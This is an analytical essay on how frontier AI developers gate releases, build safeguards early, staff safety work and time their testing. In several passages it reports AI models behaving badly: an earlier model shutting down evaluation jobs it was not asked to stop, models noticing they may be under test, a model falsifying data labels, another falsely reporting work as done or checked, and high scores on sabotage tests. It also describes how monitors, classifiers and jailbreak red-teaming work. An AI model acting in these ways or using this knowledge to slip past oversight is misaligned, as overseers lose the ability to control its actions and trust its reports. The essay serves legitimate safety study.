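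The review missed the most concerning behaviour. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) notes that Anthropic later acknowledged this behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use. Anthropic had been worried about long tasks in which the model had network access, and it found these hard to test in a short time. In one incident, a user asked an earlier version of the model to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down other jobs as well.

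A day of testing is too short partly because some tasks take longer than a day. Testers can run a thousand sessions in parallel, but they cannot observe the third day of a three-day task. A day of testing can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something destructive in one session out of 10,000. Reviewers who check 1,000 sessions have a 9.5% chance of seeing it. If 2,000 employees then run ten sessions each on the first day of wide use, the chance that it happens at least once that day is 86%.

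Even if reviewers had seen no failures in 1,000 sessions, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 20,000 sessions a day, that would be about 60 failures a day.

These calculations also assume that the model behaves the same way in a review as in actual use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. It did so most often in scenarios relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

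A short review is still useful because it takes one day and can catch a model that misbehaves often or blatantly. Passing it is better treated as permission for a monitored trial than as a finding that the model is safe. Verma and Tkeshelashvili reach a similar conclusion and recommend staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Under that approach, a few employees might use the model first, with limited permissions, and each expansion of access would need a new decision based on the monitoring results.

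### Internal gates at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that such a model's persistence helps it solve hard problems but also gives it more chances to do something unwanted. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment on long tasks.

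At both companies, staff use revealed problems that an earlier check had missed. OpenAI had restricted the early use, which probably limited how much harm the failures could do. It could also suspend its approval by withdrawing access, which is harder once thousands of employees rely on a model.

By November 2026, OpenAI required a review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes. For internal use, it tests alignment and closely monitors what the model does, and for release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview had a fixed length and was arranged for that one model, while OpenAI's reviews are a standing requirement. A fixed length lets staff know when they will get the model, but the review can end before the reviewers have enough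 evidence.

OpenAI also made its stops faster. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other problems, staff can order a halt, which will stop the model's output within 35 seconds.

The 35 seconds are counted from the halt order. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning, and then gave the teams another 30 minutes to decide whether the alarm was false. If those times still apply, a model could continue for about an hour before the halt order, so nearly all of the delay comes from finding and judging the problem. The automatic stop avoids that delay, but only for events a machine can recognise without much judgement.

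### Who decides on release

At OpenAI, the evidence for a release goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, ask for further evaluation or call for stronger protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

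The extent of the committee's power is less clear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring into a public benefit corporation, writes that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions and could halt a release. Such a right would be much stronger than reviewing decisions executives had already made. The group considers this one of the most important responsibilities OpenAI's nonprofit kept.

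The evidence has to address severe harm, which OpenAI's legal framework defines as including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI uses test results to inform its conclusion, which is a "holistic judgment". If it accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that would make them invalid. Staff would then know to reopen the decision if, for example, a customer wanted to connect laboratory equipment to a model that OpenAI had accepted because it had no such access.

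A developer that decides against release at this gate may still use the model internally. OpenAI prevented public misuse of GPT-6.1 Astra by shelving it, but shelving a model does not by itself prevent theft or harm during staff use.

Outsiders can object after a release if the company has published its rules. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and possibly California's SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, saying it was "confident in our compliance" (Fortune, 2026). Such an allegation comes too late to stop the release, but it gives the company a reason to keep better evidence for the next one. OpenAI has since let in outside assessors, though NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that their access was much more restricted than OpenAI's chief executive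 had promised.

Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists escalation to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust for high-risk cases. Google DeepMind's plans went to internal councils when a model reached an alert threshold. Under Anthropic's current policy, the board and the trust must approve some Risk Reports.

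Anthropic's executives used their discretion when they withheld Mythos Preview from general release, the company's best-known refusal. The company states that nothing in its policy required this, and it had judged catastrophic risks under the policy to be low. Executives can be more careful than the rules require, but employees and outsiders have little to appeal to if the next decision is less cautious.

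### Government access before release

An executive order in June 2026 gave the US government a role in release decisions. It called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned to the market on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice.

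If so, the public cannot read its rules. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer planning its next model would want to know what evidence the government expects, who weighs it, and how to contest the result. The June withdrawal shows that a refusal can be expensive, but not how to avoid one.

Thirty days may be enough for officials to run their own tests, particularly if they have prepared them in advance, but it is too short to build most safeguards. In the first section's hypothetical run, a misuse filter took five months. If officials found a serious problem on the last day of testing, the developer would have to choose between a long delay, a limited release and going ahead without the filter.

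Developers have supported some government involvement. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI also presents its programme for outside assessors as fulfilling commitments under a "White House Accord". Unlike a company's own reviewers, government testers do not profit from the release. But they have interests of their own, and when their criteria are unpublished, it is hard to tell a safety decision from a political one.

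### The burden of proof

Each gate needs a rule for inconclusive evidence, because the choice of rule can change the decision. A developer could proceed unless tests show that the model is dangerous, or require stronger protections unless tests rule the danger out.

Suppose a company thinks, before testing, that there is a 30% chance its new model has some dangerous ability. The test never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses the ability, and the model passes. Assume that "shown to be dangerous" means a probability of at least 90%, and "ruled out" means a probability below 5%.

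| Test | Chance of missing the ability | Probability of the ability after a pass | Rule: proceed unless shown to be dangerous | Rule: add protections unless ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 30% | Proceed | Add protections |
| Weak test | 50% | 18% | Proceed | Add protections |
| Strong test | 10% | 4% | Proceed | Proceed |

For the weak test, the calculation is (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7), or about 18%.

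The rules also give the company different incentives to test. A company that can proceed until someone shows that the model is dangerous gains nothing from replacing the weak test with the strong one, because a test that finds something will only slow it down. If the company has to rule the danger out first, it has a commercial reason to invest in elicitation, because a better test can save it from paying for the protections.

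The right cut-off depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would prevent $1 billion in damage that a dangerous model would certainly cause if released without it. The safeguard is worth adding if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If the only available protection is a delay that costs $600 million, the cut-off rises to 60%. But if the damage would be $100 billion, the same delay is worthwhile above 0.6%. A company should therefore often stop to avoid the worst outcomes even when the evidence of danger is far from conclusive.

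OpenAI has adopted the more cautious rule in several places. *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a brief Bloomberg item, reported that the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk. OpenAI's legal framework describes classifying models as a precaution, even without direct evidence that they had reached a threshold. The 30-minute rule for alarms works the same way, because staff can continue only if they establish that the alarm is false.

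Astra was a more disruptive example. After OpenAI determined that the model might have Critical cyber capability, it required its strictest security for work involving Astra. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but it was less confident than before and relied more on its best judgement. If it had been strictly required to rule the danger out, that drop in confidence might have triggered further protections, even though the conclusion had not changed.

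The cautious rule gets harder to follow as models approach a threshold, because tests will be able to rule out less. Eventually every new model will need the protections. A company can manage this if it has already built them, but otherwise it will face pressure to relax the rule after each inconclusive test.

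## Building safeguards before they are known to be needed

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI put strong protections on models they had not shown to be dangerous. They could do this only because they had started building the protections long before.

### Why safeguards take months

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built the language models that serve as classifiers in its misuse filter. Staff first sorted possible uses of Claude into those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permissible, and those that might be permissible but were close to dangerous ones. They generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. Red-teamers then tried to get past the filter, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. It also had to reduce false alarms before customers could use the system.

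Before training a filter, OpenAI worked with biosecurity experts to map the stages of making a biological weapon and pick out unavoidable steps where AI would help an attacker most. It then wrote detailed rules, also before training, about which answers a model may give.

Finding people to test the safeguards is also hard. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that most people who are good at defeating safeguards know too little biology to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience defeating safeguards. OpenAI recruits both and pairs them for the most sophisticated tests.

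Securing a model's weights affects equipment and tools across the company. Anthropic added more than 100 controls for ASL-3, the safety level it had defined for models that might help novices make weapons. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes the weights slow to steal because they are so large. In a hypothetical case, a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than 11 days at 1 megabyte a second, which would give the company time to notice. To set these limits, Anthropic had to work out how data normally leaves its systems.

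Companies rarely publish lead times, but they have published some dates.

| Safeguard | What the company has disclosed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | In development by October 2024, active in May 2025 | At least 7 months |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | "More than a year of efforts" by July 2025 | More than 12 months |
| Anthropic's automated attacks on its own filters | Goal set in February 2026, met in October | At least 7 months |
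| Anthropic's prototype for checking which weights produced an output | Work under way by April 2026, finished by the end of September | About 6 months |
| General hardening of Anthropic's internal systems | Under way by May 2026, due in July 2027 | About 14 months, if on time |

Most of these periods start when the company first mentioned the work in public, so the true lead times may be longer. But a company willing to move more people onto the work might have finished sooner.

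### When it pays to build early

Let p be the chance that the next model crosses a capability threshold, L the safeguard's lead time in weeks, d the cost of each week's delay, and c the cost of building the safeguard. A company that intends to hold the model back until it is protected should build early if

p × L × d > c.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of crossing the threshold, the safeguard takes 10 weeks to build, and each week of delay costs 4 units. The expected cost of delay is 0.3 × 10 × 4 = 12 units. If the safeguard costs 6 units, the company should build it now. Building now would break even at a 15% chance of crossing the threshold, since 6 / (10 × 4) = 0.15. This figure is useful because managers may be able to agree that the chance is above 15% even though nobody can estimate it precisely.

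The formula assumes that the company discovers the problem on the planned release date. With four weeks' warning, the delay shrinks to six weeks and the break-even chance rises to 25%. The formula also leaves out the cost of the safeguard, which a company that waits and then crosses the threshold must pay on top of the cost of the delay. Including it in the original example lowers the break-even chance to 6 / (40 + 6), or about 13%.

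Lead time matters more. If a safeguard costs 6 units and takes 40 weeks to build, building it early is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is above 3.75%. If it takes two weeks, that chance has to exceed 75%, so the company can reasonably wait. In practice, slower safeguards tend to cost more, which offsets part of this difference.

The formula counts only the company's own costs. Suppose the chance of crossing the threshold is 10%, so the expected cost of delay is 0.1 × 40, or 4 units, and the company decides not to build the safeguard. Now suppose tests miss the dangerous ability one time in five, and releasing the model unprotected would do 500 units of damage to other people. Counting that damage, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 500), or 13.2 units, more than twice the cost of the safeguard.

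As with any if-then commitment, the result also depends on whether the company would actually wait. If managers in the original example think there is a 60% chance that they would release anyway, the expected loss from delay falls from 12 units to 4.8, and the safeguard no longer looks worth building.

### Claude Opus 4

After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Anthropic decided to put enhanced protections on its next frontier model even if it had not established that the model needed them. Sonnet 3.7 was well below the threshold for weapons assistance but had improved on some related tasks. Anthropic wanted to have the protections ready in time and to start learning from their use.

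Claude Opus 4 followed in May. If Anthropic had started building the safeguards only after Sonnet 3.7, seven months of work would have ended in late September, four months after Opus 4's release.

Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic made the classification as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that the model had. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, had improved less and did not get the new protections.

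Anthropic turned on the classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. It added slower monitoring of past conversations, rewards for people who reported ways around the classifiers, and a process for fixing those weaknesses within days or weeks. The company concentrated on universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, because making a weapon takes repeated help over a long time. It did not aim to block single facts that anyone could look up.

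Anthropic had said it might return Opus 4 to the older protections if further tests showed that they were enough. By February 2026, it instead described its most powerful models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with such weapons. Yet it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-resourced randomised trial. The decision to use stronger protections was sensible given what Anthropic knew in May 2025, but later results have not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous. The absence of an attack would not show whether it was dangerous either, since effective safeguards would also prevent one.

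### OpenAI's biological safeguards

On 18 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create biological threats. It had already introduced early versions of its protections on weaker models such as o3 and used that experience to improve its monitors and human review. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes a company official as saying that the protections required "near perfection".

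A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High. OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the one before it, because each improvement might be too small to cause concern.

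The test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten biology questions that required a thorough literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the agent did no better than earlier models. Seven outside experts thought it could help trained researchers considerably, but found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

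OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. The company also ran two monitors. The first picked out conversations about biology, and the second checked those conversations for dangerous content. Staff reviewed suspicious accounts and could ban them.

None of the automated layers was close to perfect. On difficult prompts from biologists who were trying to defeat it, the model answered safely 87.9% of the time. The first monitor caught 96.0% of biology content, and the second caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test. If the layers fail independently, the share of such attempts that gets through all of them is

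(1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) = 0.024, or 2.4%.

Someone who made 100 attempts would then have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. The three figures come from different tests, so the true rate could be much higher or lower, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also needed to ban accounts. OpenAI expected that an attacker would have to question the model for weeks or months, which gives staff time to notice.

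Building safeguards early also gives outside testers something to attack before a dangerous model exists. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began by testing an older version of OpenAI's protections on o3. Over four rounds of attacks and fixes, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all of them.

In another trial, contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two quizzes about making biological weapons. On one, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect, but the trial could not reliably detect smaller ones. Participants used the product with its safeguards in place, so the trial does not show how much the model could have helped them without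 those safeguards.

*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. In August 2025, OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking as High, again without such evidence. The June forecast was therefore right about what OpenAI would soon have to protect against, but a second precautionary classification does not confirm that the first model was dangerous.

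### Planning for High cyber capability

In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025), OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. A model at that level could develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws unknown to their defenders, or meaningfully help with complex and stealthy break-ins.

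The evidence was a rise in scores on hacking challenges, from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. At that pace, a model would solve every challenge within about six weeks.

OpenAI was running monitors that could block a suspicious answer or send the request to a less capable model. It was also training its models to refuse clear abuse. It was still planning other measures, including a programme to give vetted defenders access to stronger capabilities.

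Later results support this decision better than they support the biological ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. But by August 2026 OpenAI was already dealing with the possibility that Astra might have Critical capability, so it had been right to plan for rising cyber capabilities but had prepared for too low a level.

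### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Since February 2026, Anthropic has planned many of its future safeguards through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Many of the goals require departments to cooperate, and Anthropic hopes that publishing dates will lead busy teams to prioritize the work. It thinks its promise of ASL-3 protections had this effect. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly.

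Anthropic's *Previous goals* gives the original wording and target dates of the goals it has since completed, changed or dropped.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on data retention and misuse | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| First phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" without matching physical security |
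| Policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Prototype for checking which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Automated attacks on filters that beat outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The automated attacks were the clearest success. Anthropic compared its system with the best human submissions on eight questions, against each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human programme had taken weeks or months. Red-teaming is one of the slow parts of building a classifier, so automating it could shorten the lead time for future classifiers.

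Anthropic postponed the mock research environment to spend the resources on hardening its systems generally. This was reasonable, because an attacker will look for the weakest point. But Anthropic had also come to doubt that isolated networks, one of the strongest protections against theft, would be feasible within one to two years.

The goal on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, came closest to being missed. Anthropic kept the public version up to date and assessed its models against it. It also checked a sample of its training data, but dropped this as a routine step because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. But it tested its own arguments for the model's alignment less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date, so it no longer has a dated goal for finishing that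 work.

Anthropic's stated confidence also did not predict the outcomes well in these two cases. It was only moderately confident about the automated attacks, which it finished almost three months early, but highly confident about the part of the constitution goal that fell short.

Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop training if a safeguard was not ready in time. Now it has to explain on a web page why it missed a date. The new goals are more achievable, and outsiders can see when one is missed.

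Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, but the general hardening is not due until 1 July 2027. If both dates hold, Anthropic could have such systems for several months before it finishes securing them.

### The cost of protecting too much

Filters block legitimate work as well as attacks. In OpenAI's hard test, about 35% of the content the second monitor flagged was not dangerous. That share could be far higher in ordinary use, because real attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million biology conversations are dangerous, and a monitor catches 84% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would block 84 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

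Many of the people affected would be scientists. OpenAI's category of high-risk biology includes some work on vaccines and drugs, and the company chose to withhold detailed laboratory help from the general public. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer exemptions to vetted users, but OpenAI was still building its exemption programme when it released ChatGPT agent. Anthropic limited its exemptions to organisations with which it had an established relationship, which leaves out a student or a new laboratory.

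The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often use the same techniques. OpenAI acknowledges that no system could completely prevent misuse without severely hampering defence.

The calculation should include these costs. If running the safeguard costs half a unit a week in refused work and extra computing, 20 weeks of use add 10 units to the original 6. The break-even chance rises from 15% to 40%, so a 30% chance is no longer enough. The company could instead build the safeguard early and leave it off until a test raises a serious doubt. This would save most of the running cost, but the company would lose the practice that Anthropic and OpenAI gained from using their filters before they were sure they needed them.

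Precautionary classification also becomes less informative as companies use it more widely. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Once a company puts all its models in the same category, nobody can use the category to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. The company also has less reason to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, because it would use the same protections either way.

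A company can limit this problem by continuing to publish test results for models it has already classified and by specifying what evidence would justify weaker protections. It also needs to start work on the safeguards for the next threshold as soon as it adopts the precaution for the current one. Those safeguards will probably take longer to build, and a model may already need them by the time the category next changes.

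## Staff, compute and time for safety work

Building safeguards early takes people and chips that a developer could otherwise use to make its models more capable. The developer has to divide them before a run, when it does not know whether the model will need routine tests or months of emergency work. It has four options, all of which Anthropic uses: keep a standing safety team, move in staff from other work when a problem appears, bring in outside evaluators, or have AI systems do some of the testing.

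### How large a team to keep

Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that its next run will need 30 safety staff, a 25% chance that it will need 50, and a 15% chance that a large jump in capabilities will mean it needs 120. Each person hired costs one unit, whether or not they are needed, and each person the company is short costs it five units in delay. Hiring another person then makes sense if the chance of needing them is above 1/5, or 20%. The chance of needing more than 30 people is 40% and the chance of needing more than 50 is 15%, so the company should hire 50, even though a large jump would leave it 70 people short.

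That result includes only the cost of the company's own delay. If a shortage also harms other people, and including that harm raises the cost of the shortage to ten units, the cut-off falls to 10% and the right team size is 120 people.

Keeping spare staff is also less wasteful than the calculation suggests, because they can do research and build safeguards while they wait. *The Checklist*, an essay written from Anthropic's point of view, expects most of the company's safety work to come before the most serious dangers arrive. It adds that this work depends on access to frontier technology, so a company that took too much away from capability research might have less to study. The argument is reasonable but also convenient for a company that wants to keep most of its people on capabilities.

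A standing team can also shrink. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working there on the long-term safety of very capable AI had left.

No current public figure exists for the share of technical staff who work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks, but he gave no number. Staff figures would also be hard to compare, since one company might count the engineers who protect its weights as safety staff and another might not.

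### Moving people when an alarm sounds

In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had moved from capability work to safety, and that more than 100 others were moving. That is a lot of people, but it is unclear how long they will stay or what share of the company's capability researchers they make up.

Anthropic had also just delayed the pretraining of its next model, which may have left some staff with less to do. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had reached a natural point to switch from pretraining to post-training. If so, the extra people would still be useful, but the move would be weak evidence of how many Anthropic would spare in the middle of a run.

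New arrivals also take time to become useful. Suppose the company in the example moves in the 70 people it lacks. Each needs four weeks of training, and for every five newcomers, one experienced member of the team spends those weeks teaching. After T weeks, where T is at least four, the reserve has added

70 × (T − 4) − 14 × 4 person-weeks of work.

Until 4.8 weeks have passed, the company has done less safety work in total than if it had moved nobody. After ten weeks, the reserve has added 364 person-weeks, about half of what 70 trained people would have done in that time.

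Some safety jobs need much less training than others. OpenAI's RL safety work includes improving the reward models that score a model's attempts, and stopping models from exploiting weaknesses in their graders and tools. A researcher who has been using RL to improve a model's coding already knows those systems and could start almost at once. So could an engineer assigned to move training jobs to better-isolated computers. But few capability researchers know enough biology to judge whether a model is helping with a weapon, and designing a test that a model will not recognise as a test is itself a research problem. No public figures show how soon reassigned staff became productive at any frontier developer.

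Reassigned staff are also better placed to build safeguards than to judge whether a run should go ahead, because someone who expects to return to a capability team in three months may hesitate to veto its project.

A company can avoid most of the delay by training its reserve beforehand. In the example, that would take 336 person-weeks (70 × 4 of training and 14 × 4 of teaching), which is 12% of the 2,800 needed to employ another 70 safety staff throughout a 40-week run. Reserve members would also need refresher courses as tests and tools change.

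### Two promises of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company, which was growing quickly, acquired more.

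Suppose a company's chips can do 100 units of work in the first year and its capacity doubles every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. If the promise means 20 units every year, the team gets 80 units, or 5.3% of the total. If it means 20 units spread over all four years, the team gets 1.3%. OpenAI did not specify which it meant.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the ten-month-old team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and had never given it close to 20%. OpenAI may have intended to provide most of the compute later in the four years, but without a yearly schedule, the team could not show that it was getting less than promised.

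In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing added roughly 20% to the monitored models' inference compute (the compute used to run them), or about a sixth of the combined total. This 20% is separate from the superalignment team's share. Monitoring compute rises with the amount of monitored activity, so a company that requires monitoring cannot quietly let it fall behind, as could have happened with the superalignment team's share. However, none of this compute goes to research into making later models safer.

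The 20% is an average that varies substantially between workloads. OpenAI's monitoring begins with cheap detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems on to automated investigators, which use much more compute. To see how the cost could change, suppose the detectors add 2% and the investigators use three times as much compute as the activity they examine. If the detectors pass on 6% of activity, the overhead is

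2% + 6% × 3 = 20%.

If a new model acts strangely and the detectors flag 12% of cases for further checks, the overhead rises to 38%. A developer that budgets for the average overhead would run short of compute with the models that most need watching. It could hold some chips in reserve, or plan to run fewer copies of the model until staff understand the alarms.

No frontier developer has published the share of its total compute that goes to safety. Figures for single purposes, such as the 1% that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set aside for elicitation, do not measure that share.

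### Days or months to test

Time is harder to add than staff or chips. Suppose a set of tests takes 30 days. A company can divide 20 days of the work among more people, but the other 10 are spent watching long tasks or waiting for trial results, which extra staff cannot speed up. Doubling the staff cuts the total to 20 days and ten times the staff cuts it to 12, but no number of people can bring it below 10.

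The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for tests that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

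OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It also said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates. Early access helps testers get their tools working before the final version arrives, and automation can explain why a test that once took weeks now takes hours. But automated tests do not help find abilities that nobody has yet written a test for, which was the GPT-4 tester's problem.

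Short testing periods were still common in 2026. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, lists the models it has examined before release on its *Scheming research* page. It had three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41% to 51% of samples it mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

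METR (2026) ran a deliberately quick check on Claude Mythos 5, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. It wanted to establish an upper limit on what the model could do, but the tasks were too easy, so it had to rely partly on background trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. More days with the model would not have been enough, because METR also needed harder tasks, which take time to write and have to be ready before the model arrives.

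There are few public figures on how long developers' own staff tested their 2026 models. Internal warnings can come late. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that senior safety staff told Amodei only days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that, without the right safeguards, people might use the model to help create biological weapons. Other safety work can take time away from testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its testing in August while it improved its security.

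Safety testing on a schedule independent of releases would reduce some of the time pressure. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR examined each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release is due. Launch dates therefore don't limit the time for the work, but a model that appears just after one assessment may be in use for months before the next.

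### Letting models do the testing

Developers can expand a safety team's capacity faster with AI systems than by hiring. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Anthropic has already sped up testing of its misuse filters by automating the attacks on them.

When models run safety tests, the results are reliable only if the models report their work accurately. Mythos 5 falsely reported work as done or checked in 1.8% of the everyday uses that Anthropic sampled. At that rate, a set of 500 safety tests would contain about nine false reports. Staff can catch some of them by keeping logs that the model cannot edit and repeating a random sample of the tests. A model may also miss flaws in a closely related model when both learned those flaws from similar data.

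Deliberately bad work would be harder to catch. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and did better than people on the same tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also came close to the top score on Apollo's sabotage tests. These tests measure ability rather than inclination, but the results mean that a developer cannot count on a model being too weak to spoil a safety test unnoticed. Having an older, better-understood model check the work reduces this danger, but the older model may not understand what it is checking.

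Companies also hope that AI will speed up safety research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls their plans for this "nebulous" and doubts that they will lead to reliable alignment of superintelligent AI within a year or two. A developer can reasonably count on AI for tests its staff already know how to run, but it would be gambling if it cut research staff in the expectation that AI would invent the missing methods.

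### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators add people who do not depend on the company for their salaries or promotions. Until recently, most worked remotely and had access to one model for a few days or weeks. In October 2026 Anthropic let a team from METR work inside the company, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, the research nonprofit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably.

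| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risk assessment | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited by agreed rules | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
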